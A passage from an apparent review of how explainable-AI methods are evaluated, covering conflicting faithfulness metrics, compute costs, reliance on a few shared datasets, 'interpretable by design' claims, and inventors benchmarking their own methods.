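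Although 56% of recent papers claim to test faithfulness, conflicting criteria let authors pick a favorable metric. Gipiškis and Kurasova drew on eleven surveys and concluded that papers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics. The confusion may be a larger obstacle for practitioners. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

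The amount of computation required affects how benchmarks are run. To save computation, Li and colleagues averaged the pseudo ground truth over nine models for images and six for text, instead of the 15 its inventors suggested. They also used only 5,000 images. Retraining tests such as ROAR need even more computation. But computation does not explain well why tests of surrogates on tabular data are missing, since these only require comparing two sets of predictions. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that user studies are rare because they are slow and expensive, but they offer this only as an impression.

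### The same few datasets

For OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues chose datasets that were already widely used in explanation research. This makes results comparable, but many studies then share the peculiarities of the same data. The Adult census data, for example, are in OpenXAI and in the studies by Ayad, Burger, Furman, Seppäläinen and their colleagues, so any agreement among these five papers about Adult is closer to evidence from one case than from five. Two of OpenXAI's seven real datasets are small, with 768 and 1,000 rows.

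A shortage of data is not the reason, since *Beyond IID* found 142 datasets on which to compare prediction methods.

### "Interpretable by design"

Some authors skip evaluation because they consider their model interpretable by design and think there is nothing to test. Nauta et al. and Suh et al. both found such papers but did not count them, so it is unknown how common they are. They could be common, since about half of the papers in the newest count were mainly about interpretable-by-design models.

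The argument is partly right for a model that serves as its own explanation. Such a model cannot be unfaithful, but researchers still need to test it with readers, as the apartment experiments showed. The argument fails completely for a surrogate tree, because the tree is just as readable when it is wrong about the black box.

### Inventors as examiners

Most tests of explanation methods come from the people who invented the methods. Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 312 introduced a method. In the newest count, 77% of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Belaid and colleagues observe that researchers often publish a method with tests that highlight its advantages over earlier work.

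This makes bias likely, but the reviews do not measure it. Measuring it would require comparing the scores that methods get in their inventors' papers with the scores that outsiders report for them on the same metric. The conflicting results on T-CREx's rules don't allow this comparison, because the two studies used different measures and *CEL* introduced a competing method.

Conference habits may matter as well. In Nauta and colleagues' review, 20% to 30% of papers at the more theoretical conferences offered only examples, compared with roughly half at the more applied ones. Users do not seem to demand much more evidence. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 respondents why they had chosen a method, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 rigorous research.
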